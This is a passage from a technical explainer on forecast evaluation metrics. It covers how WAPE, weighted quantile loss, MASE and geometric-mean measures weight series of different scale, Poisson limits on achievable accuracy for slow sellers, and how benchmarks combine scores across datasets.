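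Scores for whole distributions differ in how they weight series of different scale. According to *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (2025), the CRPS puts more weight on observations with a large scale, and the quadratic score on those with a small scale. In one of the paper's examples, two forecasters predict two quantities of different scale, and which forecaster does better depends on the score.

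### Five series out of 1001

A few series can largely determine a result, as in the M-competition of 1982. Zellner had argued that a Bayesian method was the most accurate in the competition because it had the lowest root mean square error (RMSE). Armstrong and Collopy report that Chatfield re-examined the data in 1988 and found that five of the 1001 series dominated the RMSE rankings. *Forecasting and loss functions* (1988) came to the same conclusion about the mean squared error and attributed it to scale.

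A ranking that depends on a few series is likely to change with the sample. Armstrong and Collopy tested this by ranking 11 forecasting methods on five separate subsamples of 18 annual series, and 13 methods on five subsamples of quarterly series. The average rank correlation between subsamples was 0.20 for RMSE and 0.50 for MAPE. They estimated that, for one-year-ahead forecasts, a comparison by RMSE needs 170 series to be as conclusive as a comparison by MAPE with 49.

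This evidence overstates the problem for the wQL, which does not square the errors. In the running example, A accounts for 98.8% of the squared errors but 88% of the absolute errors. The size of the problem for the wQL depends on how unequal the series are.

### Sales across many products

Salinas and colleagues plotted the average weekly sales of Amazon's items and found an approximate power law over a few orders of magnitude. This means that a few items sell very large amounts, most sell very little, and no size is typical. Grouping the items by sales volume does not help much, because each group is about as skewed as the whole.

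The published plot has no axis labels because the data are private, so the steepness of the curve is unknown. As a textbook example, suppose that the item ranked k-th sells 1/k as much as the bestseller. Among 500,000 items, the top ten would then account for 21% of all units sold, and the top 1% for 66%. The other 495,000 items would together have about a third of the weight in a pooled wQL.

Small series can still decide a pooled score if there are enough of them. One dataset used by Wolff and colleagues has about 100 million series. Of these, 90% had no sales in the previous year and 0.0007%, or roughly 700, sold more than 10,000 units each. The researchers stress the large impact of these fast sellers on the loss, but their results qualify this. A model variant that forecasts zero for every product without recent sales was 3.3% worse than the baseline on the fast sellers at the median,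 yet it had the lowest median loss overall. The final model was 2.0% better than the baseline on the fast sellers but worse on the millions of products that sell between 2 and 52 units a year.

### Training on fast and slow sellers

The weighting also affects how forecasters train their models. DeepAR learns from small batches of examples. If these were drawn uniformly, they would rarely include the few fast sellers, so the model would fit them poorly. Salinas and colleagues therefore drew examples with a probability proportional to the item's scale, which they set to one plus its average sales. They add that accurate forecasts for fast sellers may matter more to the business. The likelihood DeepAR is trained on does not weight items by volume, so this sampling also brings the training closer to the ρ-risk.

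On 39,700 Amazon series, DeepAR had an average risk of 0.77 relative to the baseline, compared with 1.17 for a version of the network that sampled uniformly. On car parts, whose sales do not follow a power law, the scores were closer, at 0.94 and 0.99. The uniform version also lacked DeepAR's rescaling of inputs and outputs, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of sampling from that of rescaling.

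Sampling large series more often can worsen forecasts for small ones. The baseline of Wolff and colleagues sampled products in proportion to sales above the 80th percentile of sales and uniformly below it. When they lowered this cutoff to the 10th percentile, the model over-forecast products that had sold nothing in the previous year. The loss at the 0.9 quantile rose by 33% for those products and by 2.4% overall.

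In *Goldilocks*, a 2025 paper from Amazon, Quenneville-Bélair assumes that every unit of demand matters equally, whether as a lost sale or as a product in storage. The method sorts products by sales velocity, meaning total demand per year, and cuts the list into 100 segments with equal total demand. The top segment may contain a handful of products and the bottom one a vast number. The simplest training scheme picks a random segment and then a random product from it, so a product's chance of selection is roughly proportional to its sales, as in DeepAR. Other schemes favour segments on which the model currently does badly, and a temperature setting controls how strongly Goldilocks favours them.

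The paper scores the results with a weighted CRPS,

0.7 · wQL at 0.5 + 0.3 · wQL at 0.9,

leaving out the factor 2. The weights come from the midpoint between the two levels, 0.7. The median stands in for all levels below the midpoint and the 0.9-quantile for all levels above it.

| Training scheme | Amazon, later year | M5, not used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Random segment | 0.533 | 0.463 |
| Probability proportional to current loss | 0.823 | 0.458 |
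| Goldilocks, temperature 2 | 0.673 | 0.433 |
| All-zero forecast | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Goldilocks did best on the M5 retail data, 6.5% ahead of the random segments, but only at this temperature. At temperatures of 1 and 1.5, it did worse than the random segments. On Amazon's own products, the random segments did best, and the version of Goldilocks in the table did worse than forecasting zero for everything. The networks trained for only 20,000 steps, so the ranking could change with longer training.

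### Changing the unit of one series

If the shop in the running example records product A in thousands, A's targets become 1.0 and 1.2, and its errors become 0.1 and 0.06. MAPE stays at 43.3%, because 0.1 / 1.0 is the same as 100 / 1000. The total error falls to 0.16 + 18 + 3 = 21.16 and the total target to 2.2 + 180 + 5 = 187.2, so the WAPE rises from 7.6% to 11.3% even though the sales and forecasts are the same.

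This matters because it affects methods differently. For example, a rival method with total errors of 120 units on A, 36 on B and 6 on C has a smaller error than the original forecasts on A but twice their error on B and C.

| Unit for product A | WAPE, original forecasts | WAPE, rival method |
|---|---|---|
| Single units | 7.6% | 6.8% |
| Pairs | 7.86% | 7.94% |
| Thousands | 11.3% | 22.5% |

The rival wins when A is counted in single pieces and loses badly when A is counted in thousands. In single pieces, its error is 40 lower on A and 21 higher on B and C combined, so counting A in any unit larger than about 1.9 pieces reverses the ranking. If A is a sock, counting pairs instead of single socks is enough to reverse it.

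The wQL and WAPE are percentages, so it is easy to overlook that they can depend on the units of the series. Changing the unit of every series by the same factor has no effect, because it multiplies the numerator and the denominator equally, but changing the unit of only one series alters its weight.

*Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (Stepka, Potosnak et al., 2026) shows that the same thing happens in training. Foundation models learn from many unrelated datasets to forecast series they have never seen. They usually divide each series by a measure of its scale, b, and multiply the forecast by b at the end. If the training loss is computed after this last step, every error is multiplied by b. The series' gradient is then b times as large under the quantile loss and b² times as large under the squared error. Computing the loss before the last step, with the target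 also divided by b, removes this factor.

To test how a dataset's scale affects training, Stepka and colleagues multiplied four of eight public datasets by 10, trained a network with squared error, and repeated this for different choices of the four. With the loss in original units, a dataset's average error during training was 26.8% lower when it had been multiplied by 10. With the loss on rescaled targets, the difference was below 0.002%.

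They also pretrained four forecasting models with targets in original units and with rescaled targets, and scored each version on six benchmarks. Rescaling gave a lower MASE in all 24 comparisons and a lower wQL in 21. The three exceptions were all on M-competition data. On the series of the 1982 competition, rescaling improved the MASE of a small version of Chronos-2 by 21.3% but worsened its wQL by 11.7%. This is probably because training in original units gives more weight to large series, as wQL does and MASE does not. The effect was usually too small to matter, since rescaling improved both measures in the other 21 comparisons.

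Of the 24 published foundation models in their survey, 14 compute the loss in original units and 7 on rescaled targets. They could not classify the other three. Only nine papers state the choice explicitly.

### When pooling is meaningful

Pooling makes sense when the series share a unit and each unit of error costs about the same in every series. For example, an electricity supplier may have to buy any shortfall at one price per kilowatt-hour, whichever meter caused it. A common unit alone is not enough. A grocer can weigh both saffron and potatoes in kilograms, but a forecast that is 5 kg too high costs far more for saffron.

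Wolff and colleagues consider volume weighting reasonable for supply chains but risky for general-purpose models, because large marketplaces and products that already sell well dominate the loss. Forecasts for new products and emerging markets can then get less accurate, which they describe as a self-reinforcing bias. AutoGluon recommends wQL or WAPE if popular products matter more, and a measure scaled separately for each series if all series matter equally.

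The alternatives to pooling remove most or all of the dependence on units, but each gives some series a weight that is hard to justify.

### One ratio for each series

The simplest alternative is to compute the wQL for each series separately and average the results. Ashok and colleagues normalise each target separately because their targets come from four simulators whose outputs have very different scales. In the running example, the average WAPE of the three products is 25.8% for the original forecasts and 48.5% for the rival method, whatever unit the shop uses for A.

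Small series now dominate the result. Product C sold only five units in two days but accounts for more than three quarters of the 25.8%. With thousands of series, a few with very low sales can outweigh the rest.

*Measuring forecasting accuracy* (Davydenko and Fildes, 2013) uses data from a European maker of household and personal care products, where software forecast monthly demand for 412 products and staff adjusted 4,779 of the forecasts by hand. The average ratio of error to mean sales was 0.36 before the adjustments and 0.37 after them, so the adjustments seemed to make the forecasts slightly worse. Without the most extreme 5% of the ratios, the average was 0.33 before and 0.31 after, so the adjustments seemed to help.

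### MASE and the scaled quantile loss

*Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* proposed to divide by how hard the series was to forecast in the past instead of by how large it is. For a series with T past values and a season of m steps (7 for daily sales with a weekly pattern), the scale is the average past error of the seasonal naive forecast:

a = (1 / (T − m)) · Σ |y at step t − y at step t − m|, for t from m + 1 to T.

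The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides the average absolute error of each series by that series' scaling factor *a*, then averages over the series. The scaled quantile loss (SQL) does the same with the quantile loss, averaged over the quantile levels. *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) notes that SQL at the 0.5 quantile alone equals MASE.

MASE has no unit, because the scale a is in the same unit as the errors. It also does not depend on the zero point, because a is computed only from differences. A temperature series therefore has the same MASE in Celsius and in kelvin. Since a is known before the forecast, the median remains the best forecast.

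Suppose a is 100 for product A, 10 for B and 2 for C. The original forecasts miss by an average of 80, 9 and 1.5 units a day, which gives scaled errors of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.75 and a MASE of 0.82. The rival method has a MASE of 1.30.

A method can have a MASE above 1 and still be more accurate than the seasonal naive forecast. In the experiments of Stepka and colleagues, the seasonal naive forecast had a MASE of 2.12 on the 1982 M-competition series and 1.08 on a set of grocery sales. MASE scales errors by how much a series changed over one season in the past, but forecasts may reach several seasons ahead, when the series has had more time to change. It is safer to compare a method's MASE with that of the seasonal naive forecast on the same test data.

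MASE is misleading when a is tiny. If C had sold almost the same number every day, with an a of 0.05, its scaled error would be 30 and the MASE of the original forecasts would rise to 10.6. A method that forecast A and B perfectly but missed C by 2 units a day would score worse than the original forecasts, at 13.3.

Slow sellers can cause the same problem. Suppose a product sold one unit on a single day of the past year. Only two of the 358 weekly differences are nonzero, so a is 0.0056. If the product starts selling five units a day while the model still forecasts zero, its scaled error is 895. If the other 999 products in a set of 1,000 have an average MASE of 0.8, this one raises the overall average to 1.7.

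When a is exactly zero, the result depends on the software. AutoGluon's fev library drops the series. *Hopformer* (2026) does the same, leaving the score undefined and averaging over the rest. *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?* (2026) adds a small constant to the denominator, and fev offers a minimum denominator as an option. If C had never changed in the past, dropping it would give a MASE of 0.85, while a minimum of 0.01 would give 50.6 for the same forecasts.

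Dropping series also means that two measures in one table may cover different data. *Hopformer* points out that a product with no sales in the test period can have a defined MASE but an undefined MAPE.

*This Time is Different* (2025) has this problem in its computer-monitoring data, where some series are nearly constant, and reports results for those series separately. For intermittent demand, Damato and colleagues used the loss of the series' own past quantiles as the scale, which is zero only if all the past values are identical.

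### Geometric means of relative errors

Davydenko and Fildes object to MASE's arithmetic mean as well as its denominator. If a method halves a benchmark's error on one series and doubles it on another, the error ratios are 0.5 and 2. Their average is 1.25, so the method appears 25% worse than the benchmark. If the two swap roles, the ratios are 2 and 0.5, and the benchmark appears 25% worse than the method.

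The geometric mean avoids this contradiction. Davydenko and Fildes (2016), in *Forecast Error Measures*, set out the procedure for their average relative mean absolute error (AvgRelMAE). For each series, divide the method's mean absolute error in the test period by the benchmark's to get a ratio r. Take its logarithm, multiply it by the number of forecasts n for that series, add up the results, divide by the total number of forecasts and take the exponential:

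AvgRelMAE = exp( Σ n · ln r / Σ n ).

Ratios of 0.5 and 2 now average to 1. With the original forecasts as the benchmark, the rival method has ratios of 0.75, 2 and 2 on the three products, and its AvgRelMAE is 1.44 in any unit. If the logarithms contain outliers, the procedure trims the top and bottom 5%. This distorts the result less than trimming MAPE does, because the logarithms are distributed more symmetrically.

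The data on staff adjustments show how much the choice of measure matters.

| Measure | Software forecast | After staff adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 47.9% | 56.9% |
| Median absolute percentage error | 25.0% | 20.0% |
| MASE | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| AvgRelMAE, relative to the software | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The staff's adjustments made the forecasts much worse according to MAPE but improved them according to the other three measures. Davydenko and Fildes say this is partly because upward adjustments did the most damage in months with low sales, when MAPE weights errors most heavily. The finding that 57% of the adjustments improved the forecast lends some support to the more favourable result, but this count ignores how large the changes were.

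If a method forecasts one series without any error, ln r is minus infinity and the geometric mean for the whole collection is zero. *This Time is Different* therefore uses a shifted geometric mean, which adds a constant to each score before averaging and subtracts it afterwards. The geometric mean can also be biased when series have very few forecasts. With one forecast for each series, errors of 1 and 100 have a lower geometric mean (10) than two errors of 20, although they add up to more than twice as much. In the experiments of Davydenko and Fildes, the bias became negligible with more than four forecasts for each series.

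The measure also gives equal weight to equal proportional changes in error, however many units they involve. Halving the error on C and doubling it on A would leave the geometric mean at 1 but raise the shop's total error by 158.5 units. Armstrong and Collopy recommended a geometric mean for tuning models, but considered relative errors typically inappropriate for management decisions. They argue that a company's losses from bad stock forecasts depend on the money tied up in inventory or lost in sales, not on percentages.

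### Weighting by value

If losses depend on money, the series can be weighted by price. Suppose that a unit of A costs $0.50, a unit of B $8 and a unit of C $200. Multiplying the errors and targets by these prices puts them all in dollars, so pooling them is legitimate again. The WAPE is then 824 / 3540 = 23.3% for the original forecasts and 43.7% for the rival method, whose advantage on A is worth only $20. The result no longer depends on whether the shop counts A singly or in thousands, because the price of a thousand units is a thousand times the price of one.

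The M5 competition combined value weights with scaling. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025) describes the M5 data as 30,490 daily series of Walmart unit sales in three US states, along with prices. The organisers divided each series' errors by its past naive error, as in MASE but with squared errors, and then weighted the series by their dollar sales over the last 28 days of the training data. Products that hardly sold in those weeks got very little weight, which limits how much tiny denominators can distort the overall score.

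The revenue weights are fixed before the test period, so a product that was out of stock for the last month of training has a weight of zero, and its forecasts don't affect the score even if it sells well afterwards. Revenue is also only a proxy for the cost of forecast errors, since an unsold carton of milk is a total loss but an unsold lamp can still be sold later.

### Taking logarithms first

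Another option is to transform the data so that differences of scale mostly disappear. AutoGluon includes the root mean squared logarithmic error (RMSLE), the square root of the average of

( ln(1 + y) − ln(1 + f) )².

For large values, this difference is almost the same as the log accuracy ratio ln(f / y), apart from its sign. A forecast that is 10% too high therefore counts about the same for a city as for a village. Adding 1 keeps the logarithm defined when a target or forecast is zero, but negative targets still cannot be scored.

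The added 1 also makes the RMSLE depend somewhat on units again. For product A's first day, the difference of logarithms is 0.105 in single units and 0.051 in thousands. Recording A in thousands barely changes the RMSLE of the running example, from 0.306 to 0.304, because the second day of C makes up 85% of the squared total. If the shop recorded C in thousands instead, C's errors would be close to zero and the RMSLE would drop to 0.074.

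## Why an ideal forecast scores worse on slow-selling items

A forecaster may know exactly how much each product sells on average and still be unable to predict how many customers will want it tomorrow. The best WAPE such a forecaster can expect is about 8% for a product that sells 100 units a day, but about 74% for a product that sells one unit a day. In *Scaling-aware rating of count forecasts*, Tichy, Babounikau and colleagues (2022) use the term "precision scaling" for the way the best achievable score depends on the size of the quantity being forecast.

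### The best possible score at each sales rate

The Poisson distribution describes a shop with many customers who decide independently, each with a small chance of buying one unit. If the average number sold is λ, the probability of selling exactly x units is

p(x) = e^(−λ) · λ^x / x!

The variance also equals λ, so the standard deviation is √λ. A product that sells 100 times as much as another has only 10 times the standard deviation, so its sales vary a tenth as much relative to their average.

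When λ is a whole number, it is both the mean and the median, so it is the best forecast under absolute error. Because λ is the mean, the expected errors above and below it are equal, and the expected absolute error is twice the part from above. Since x · p(x) = λ · p(x − 1), that part is

Σ (x − λ) · p(x) = λ · Σ [ p(x − 1) − p(x) ] = λ · p(λ), where both sums run over x from λ + 1 upwards.

Every term in the second sum cancels except the first, so the expected absolute error is 2λ · p(λ). Dividing by the average sales, λ, gives a best WAPE of 2 · p(λ) over a large pool of such forecasts. At a rate of 10, for example, the chance of selling exactly 10 is 12.5%, so the best WAPE is 25.0%.

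| Units sold per day | Best mean absolute error | Best WAPE | Best average wQL over all levels | Best MAPE, days without sales dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 100% | 90.9% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 0.74 | 73.6% | 52.4% | 23.3% |
| 10 | 2.50 | 25.0% | 17.7% | 29% |
| 100 | 7.97 | 8.0% | 5.6% | 8% |

When the sales rate λ is about 1 or higher, the best possible WAPE is close to 80% divided by √λ, so it halves when sales quadruple. When λ is below 0.69, median sales are zero, so the best forecast is zero and its WAPE is 100%.

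Scoring the whole distribution does not remove the effect. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, point out that the expected CRPS of the true distribution is half the average distance between two independent draws from it, so the score grows with the spread of the outcomes. For Poisson counts with mean λ, the expected CRPS is exactly λ · e^(−2λ) · (I₀(2λ) + I₁(2λ)), where I₀ and I₁ are Bessel functions available in statistical software. This is the last term of the Poisson CRPS in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts with scoringRules* (2017), and dividing it by λ gives the fourth column of the table.

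### MAPE without the days that sell nothing

The last column comes from Blue Yonder's simulated supermarket, which leaves out days without sales. With those days excluded, the best MAPE is 2.5% for a product that sells once in ten days, rises to about 48% for one that sells between three and four units a day, and falls again for faster sellers.

The slowest product has a low MAPE because the measure excludes days with no sales. At a rate of 0.1, the product sells nothing on 90% of days. Nearly all the remaining days have exactly one sale, so a constant forecast of 1 is almost always right on the days that are included. The same forecast has a WAPE of 910%, because it predicts ten times the actual sales.

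A MAPE of 25% could be close to ideal for a product that sells one unit a day, impossible to achieve for one that sells four, and poor for one that sells 100.

### Reading volume as skill

Companies routinely compare scores between departments to decide which forecasts need work. This leads to an error that Tichy and colleagues call the "naïve scaling trap", which they demonstrate with forecasts constructed to be equally good everywhere.

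One study found the mixture of Poisson rates that reproduces the frequencies of 0, 1, 2 and more sales in 853,720 daily sales figures from the M5 retail data. For each figure, the study then drew a rate that could plausibly have produced that figure and used the rate as the forecast. Nobody could have issued these forecasts in advance, because they depend on the outcomes. But among all the days with a forecast of about 5, sales have the distribution that a Poisson forecast of 5 implies, and the same holds at every other rate and in every department.

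| Department | Average daily sales | Mean absolute error | WAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foods 3 | 2.45 | 0.90 | 36.8% |
| Household 1 | 1.49 | 0.74 | 49.6% |
| Hobbies 2 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 76.6% |

A manager who looked at the absolute error would try to improve Foods 3, and one who looked at the WAPE would try to improve Hobbies 2, although neither department has a problem.

Real forecasts show similar gaps. In *FreshRetailNet-50K*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) forecast demand for fresh food in Chinese cities, and one of their models had a WAPE of 37% on low-selling items and 23% on high-selling ones. They attribute the gap to sparse, volatile data that expose weaknesses in the models. But if demand were Poisson, an ideal forecaster would have the same gap between two groups whose sales differ by a factor of about 2.6. In their data, the best-selling fifth of products accounts for 52% of transactions,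 so these products sell about four times as much on average as the rest. Volume alone could explain the gap, although the paper does not give enough detail to settle this.

Comparing scores between datasets can also mislead. *FARE* (Gu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applied the pretrained model Chronos-2 to four retail datasets. The model's WAPE was 15.1% on Favorita and 68.3% on M5. The Favorita series are totals for a whole product category in a store and average about 480 units a day (the mean absolute error divided by the WAPE). The M5 series are single products in single stores and average 1.3. Gu and colleagues rightly connect the high WAPE on M5 with its many days without sales. On Favorita, the model's WAPE was more than four times what a Poisson forecaster would have at 480 units a day, so Favorita may well have more room for improvement despite its better score.

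Adding up sales across products also lowers the best possible WAPE. If 100 independent products each sell an average of one unit a day, the best possible WAPE is 73.6% for the individual products and 8.0% for their total. If a product's average sales fall from four a day to one after the holidays, its best possible WAPE rises from 39% to 74%. A company that investigates whenever WAPE exceeds 70% would then investigate a forecast that had not got worse.

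Knowing a group's average sales volume is not enough to correct for this, because the lowest possible WAPE also depends on how sales are spread across products. If half the products sell 0.1 a day and the other half sell 10, the average is about 5 and the lowest possible WAPE is 26%. If every product sells 5 a day, it is 35%.

Comparing two methods on the same series and days is much safer, because both face the same unavoidable noise, but the sizes of the improvements are still hard to compare between groups. Suppose a new method reduces the WAPE by one twentieth, from 80% to 76% on products that sell one unit a day and from 30% to 28.5% on products that sell ten units a day. It has removed about 60% of the avoidable error in the first group and 30% in the second.

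### Rating forecasts bucket by bucket

Tichy and colleagues propose a four-step method that compares each score with the best possible score at the same sales volume. All five authors worked at Blue Yonder, which has filed patent applications on the method and sells the forecasts used in one of the two tests.

1. Sort all forecasts into buckets of similar predicted sales. The buckets widen in proportion to the forecast. With five of them for every factor of ten, all forecasts between about 8 and 12.6 share one bucket. A product can be in different buckets on different days.
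2. Compute the best achievable score for each bucket from the Poisson distribution. The authors mainly use the CRPS for counts divided by average sales, which is the average wQL over all levels. The same procedure works for WAPE.
3. Compare the achieved score with reference values for imperfect forecasts, graded from "excellent" to "unacceptable".
4. Convert each bucket's position between the reference values into a rating from 0% (unacceptable) to 100% (perfect), and average the ratings, weighting each bucket by its number of forecasts.

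The reference values assume that the forecaster predicts a Poisson distribution while actual sales vary more than that. At a forecast of 10, where the Poisson variance is 10, sales with a variance of 18 define "excellent", 26 "good", 37 "OK" and 136 "unacceptable". To extend the grades to other volumes, the authors set

variance = μ + f · μ^1.5,

where μ is the forecast and f is fixed by the grade. An exponent of 1 would describe extra noise that is independent from one unit to the next, and an exponent of 2 would describe noise that moves all sales together, such as an unexpectedly busy day. They chose 1.5 as a compromise and report that real forecasts follow the resulting curves well.

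The rating also has a separate part for bias, the ratio of total forecasts to total sales in each bucket. Without it, a bucket whose forecasts are all too high or too low can look better than it is, because it is compared with the wrong reference values.

A company that wants to keep its usual measure can instead compute what the overall WAPE would have been under ideal forecasts. Tichy (2024) gives the example of a WAPE of 55%, which is hardly a concern if a perfect Poisson forecast would have scored 53% but calls for action if it would have scored 2%.

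### Ratings of five M5 models

Tichy and colleagues rated five sets of forecasts for the same four weeks of M5 data.

| Forecast | Noise rating | Bias rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal Poisson baseline | 99.9% | 98.2% |
| LightGBM, a machine-learning model based on decision trees | 66.4% | 87.6% |
| Average of the last 28 days for the same weekday | 57.4% | 53.1% |
| Yesterday's sales | 41.0% | 36.9% |
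| The same number for every product and day | 16.4% | 71.3% |

An ordinary score would probably have ranked these models similarly, but the buckets show where each one fails. Repeating yesterday's sales has almost no bias in total but is heavily biased within the buckets, because its forecasts are too low after a day without sales and too high after an unusually busy day. LightGBM's forecasts are too low for the slowest sellers.

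The noise ratings change the conclusions more in comparisons between departments. LightGBM had a WAPE of 57% in Foods 3 and 66% in Household 1, yet Household 1 has the better noise rating, 75.6% against 64.9%. The ideal baseline supports the ratings, since LightGBM's WAPE is about 1.3 times the baseline's in Household 1 and 1.5 times in Foods 3. Hobbies 2 had a noise rating of 63.5% and forecasts 14% below actual sales, so the authors recommend working on that department first.

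The ratings provide little information about very slow products. At low rates the curves for all the grades are close together, and Tichy and colleagues acknowledge that the noise score hardly distinguishes between models there. Since the overall rating weights buckets by their number of forecasts, much of the rating for a range with many slow sellers comes from the least informative buckets. A pooled wQL has the opposite weakness, because large series dominate it.

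### Forecasts for Sainsbury's

The second test covers Blue Yonder's next-day forecasts for the British supermarket chain Sainsbury's in October 2023, with more than 250 million combinations of product, shop and day.

| Product group | Mean absolute error | WAPE | Noise rating | Bias rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 1.72 | 37.3% | 88.7% | 84.3% |
| Ambient (food that needs no cooling) | 1.01 | 58.4% | 80.2% | 72.5% |
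| Non-foods | 0.50 | 75.2% | 79.3% | 64.4% |

The WAPE of non-foods is twice that of fresh products, but the noise ratings differ by less than ten points and all count as excellent. Most of the gap in WAPE comes from differences in sales volume. The buckets also showed unusually poor forecasts for the fastest-selling ambient products, which the company then investigated.

These results deserve more caution than the M5 ones, because the supplier of the forecasts also designed the test and set the grades. The analysis left out forecasts below 0.1 and all cases where the forecast was 20 or more and nothing sold. If sales follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 20, a day with no sales is extremely unlikely, so the authors treat these cases as empty shelves. But the filter would also remove cases where the product was in stock and the forecast was far too high.

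Tichy and colleagues note that the Sainsbury's forecasts are better than the M5 models' at the same sales rates. But the Sainsbury's forecasts were made one day ahead, while LightGBM forecast up to 28 days ahead without all the data a retailer has. Bucketing by sales rate corrects for volume but not for these differences in difficulty.

The grade "excellent" is also more lenient for fast sellers than it sounds. Tichy reports normalised scores of about 60% for forecasts of about 1 and about 5% for forecasts of about 1,000, and describes both as close to the Poisson limit. The limits are 52% and 1.8%, so the fast sellers' score is almost three times the best possible. It still counts as excellent because the grading formula allows a score of about 6% at that volume.

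### Why the buckets follow the forecast

Grouping products by what they actually sold makes a perfect forecast look biased. Suppose half of a shop's products sell one unit a day on average and the other half sell three, and the forecaster knows which is which. Products forecast at 1 sell 1 on average, and those forecast at 3 sell 3. But when the products are grouped by actual sales, those that sell nothing have an average forecast of 1.24 and those that sell six have an average forecast of 2.98, so the forecasts look too high for slow sellers and much too low for fast ones.

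*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) uses Bayes' rule to show that the average forecast for a given outcome depends on how common each rate is in the whole assortment, so it need not equal that outcome. Selecting days by their sales picks out lucky days when sales are high and unlucky days when they are low. This is clearest for days without sales, when any forecast above zero must look too high.

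Evaluating forecasts this way also gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate. A forecaster who expects to be questioned only after record sales or empty shelves does better by predicting extremes, even though this makes the forecasts worse overall.

### Demand that is noisier than Poisson

Independent data support the Poisson distribution as a starting point for slow sellers. Fukunaga, Takayasu and Takayasu (2016), in *Property of Fluctuations of Sales Quantities by Product Category in Convenience Stores*, analysed five months of sales at 158 Japanese shops. In most product categories, the standard deviation was close to the square root of the mean at low volumes and proportional to the mean at high volumes. They explain this with the formula

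variance = μ + c² · μ²,

where c measures how much the number of customers fluctuates, as a share of its average. It was 0.057 for cheese and 0.194 for hair-styling products.

For hair-styling products, the second term overtakes the first at about 27 units. Even at very high volumes, the best achievable WAPE would stay around 15% unless the forecaster could predict some of the changes in customer numbers. The curves of Tichy and colleagues keep falling as volume grows, so they may be too strict for very large totals.

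Bulk purchases break the assumption that each customer buys one unit. If customers arrive at random, the ratio of variance to mean equals the average purchase size, averaged over items sold rather than over customers. At Sainsbury's, 87.5% of items were bought singly, 9.8% in pairs and 1.5% in threes, which makes the ratio at least 1.16. This would raise the best score from 52% to about 56% at a rate of 1, and from 1.8% to 1.9% at a rate of 1,000. Tichy and colleagues attribute much of the gap between their forecasts and the Poisson limit to bulk purchases. That is plausible for slow sellers, but at a rate of 1,000 it would require customers to buy fast-selling products in much larger quantities than these.

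The Poisson limit is useless for some products. A hardware shop that sells bathroom tiles in lots of 200, once every 20 days, sells ten tiles a day on average. Its median daily sales are zero, so the lowest possible WAPE is 100%, compared with 25% for a product that sells an average of ten single units a day.

In a commentary on Tichy's article, Stefan de Kok, who runs a forecasting software company, makes a similar point about lumpy demand and suggests calling the Poisson curve "Estimated Best" instead of "Perfect". He also considers the grades arbitrary and would replace them with a range from a naive forecast to the estimated best. This seems a sensible simplification because a naive forecast on the same data needs no parameters from other companies. De Kok also claims that truly probabilistic measures make the correction unnecessary. This is true of checks on whether the predicted probabilities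 are right on average, but not of the CRPS or the wQL, as the table of best scores shows.

### When empty shelves improve the score

Stock-outs have the opposite effect. If a shop has eight units of a product with an average demand of ten, recorded sales cannot exceed eight. Sales then vary less than demand, so a forecast can score better than the supposed limit.

The effect can be large in fresh food. Wang and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of products were out of stock after the morning delivery and 26% by 8 p.m. A model trained on the recorded sales underestimated demand by 7.4% in periods without stock-outs. When they estimated the missing demand and trained the model on the corrected data, the bias was between 0.6% and 2.8%, depending on the estimation method.

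A bucket that beats the Poisson limit is therefore a reason to check the stock records. The bucket may also contain too few forecasts, the forecast may be biased, or the model may have been scored on its training data. Regular customers can also make sales steadier than a Poisson distribution predicts, as Fukunaga and colleagues found for weekly magazines on the day of publication. Tichy and colleagues prefer averaging the bucket ratings to rating the overall score, partly because buckets that beat the limit could otherwise offset poor forecasts in other buckets.

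### Transforming counts before scoring

Bosse and colleagues suggest a remedy that needs no buckets. They transform both forecasts and outcomes before computing the CRPS, using a function that makes the spread about equal at every volume. For Poisson counts, this function is the square root, and an ideal forecaster then has an expected CRPS of about 0.28, provided the rate is not too small. When the standard deviation is proportional to the mean, the function is the logarithm.

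Forecasters still get the best expected transformed score by reporting the whole distribution they believe, but the score no longer corresponds to units sold. The transformation also changes how much each error counts. On forecasts of COVID-19 in Europe, taking logarithms changed the ranking of models and gave more weight to missed upturns and less to missed downturns after a peak. No single function is exactly right for a shop with both slow and fast sellers, because the spread grows with the square root of sales at low volumes and in proportion to sales at high ones.

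## Combining scores from several datasets

Developers of general-purpose forecasting models test them on dozens of datasets, from supermarket sales to server loads. Each dataset yields one score, such as a wQL pooled over its series, and a benchmark must combine these scores to rank the models. Averaging across datasets introduces a second set of weights, in addition to those on the series within each dataset.

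A plain average gives most weight to the datasets that are hardest to predict. Suppose a model's WAPE is 2% on national electricity demand and 68% on daily sales of single products. Halving the electricity error lowers the average of the two by 0.5 points, while cutting the sales error by a fiftieth, to 66.6%, lowers it by 0.7 points.

Benchmarks therefore compare each score with that of a simple reference method. The usual procedure has three steps:

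1. Score every model on every dataset, along with a baseline, usually the seasonal naive forecast.
2. Divide each model's score by the baseline's score on the same dataset. A ratio of 0.8 means an error 20% below the baseline's.
3. Combine the ratios across datasets.

Taking the ratio in step 2 cancels any factor the two scores share. The model and baseline are scored on the same targets, so the sum of absolute targets cancels, and the ratio of their wQLs equals the ratio of their total quantile losses. The factor of 2 also cancels, as does the effect of a temperature scale's arbitrary zero point. On a dataset with a single series, wQL and SQL give the same ratio, because each divides the loss by a constant. The cancellation is exact only for a single test window. Software that averages scores over several windows before taking the ratio, as fev does, gives more weight to windows with small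 denominators.

### Halving one error and doubling another

Suppose a benchmark has two datasets, shop sales and electricity. Method X has half the naive forecast's WAPE on shop sales and twice its WAPE on electricity. Method Y's WAPE is closer to the naive forecast's on both.

| | Naive | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAPE on shop sales | 10% | 5% | 9% |
| WAPE on electricity | 4% | 8% | 5% |
| Arithmetic mean of ratios, naive as baseline | 1 | 1.25 | 1.08 |
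| Arithmetic mean of ratios, X as baseline | 1.25 | 1 | 1.21 |
| Geometric mean of ratios, naive as baseline | 1 | 1 | 1.06 |
| Geometric mean of ratios, X as baseline | 1 | 1 | 1.06 |
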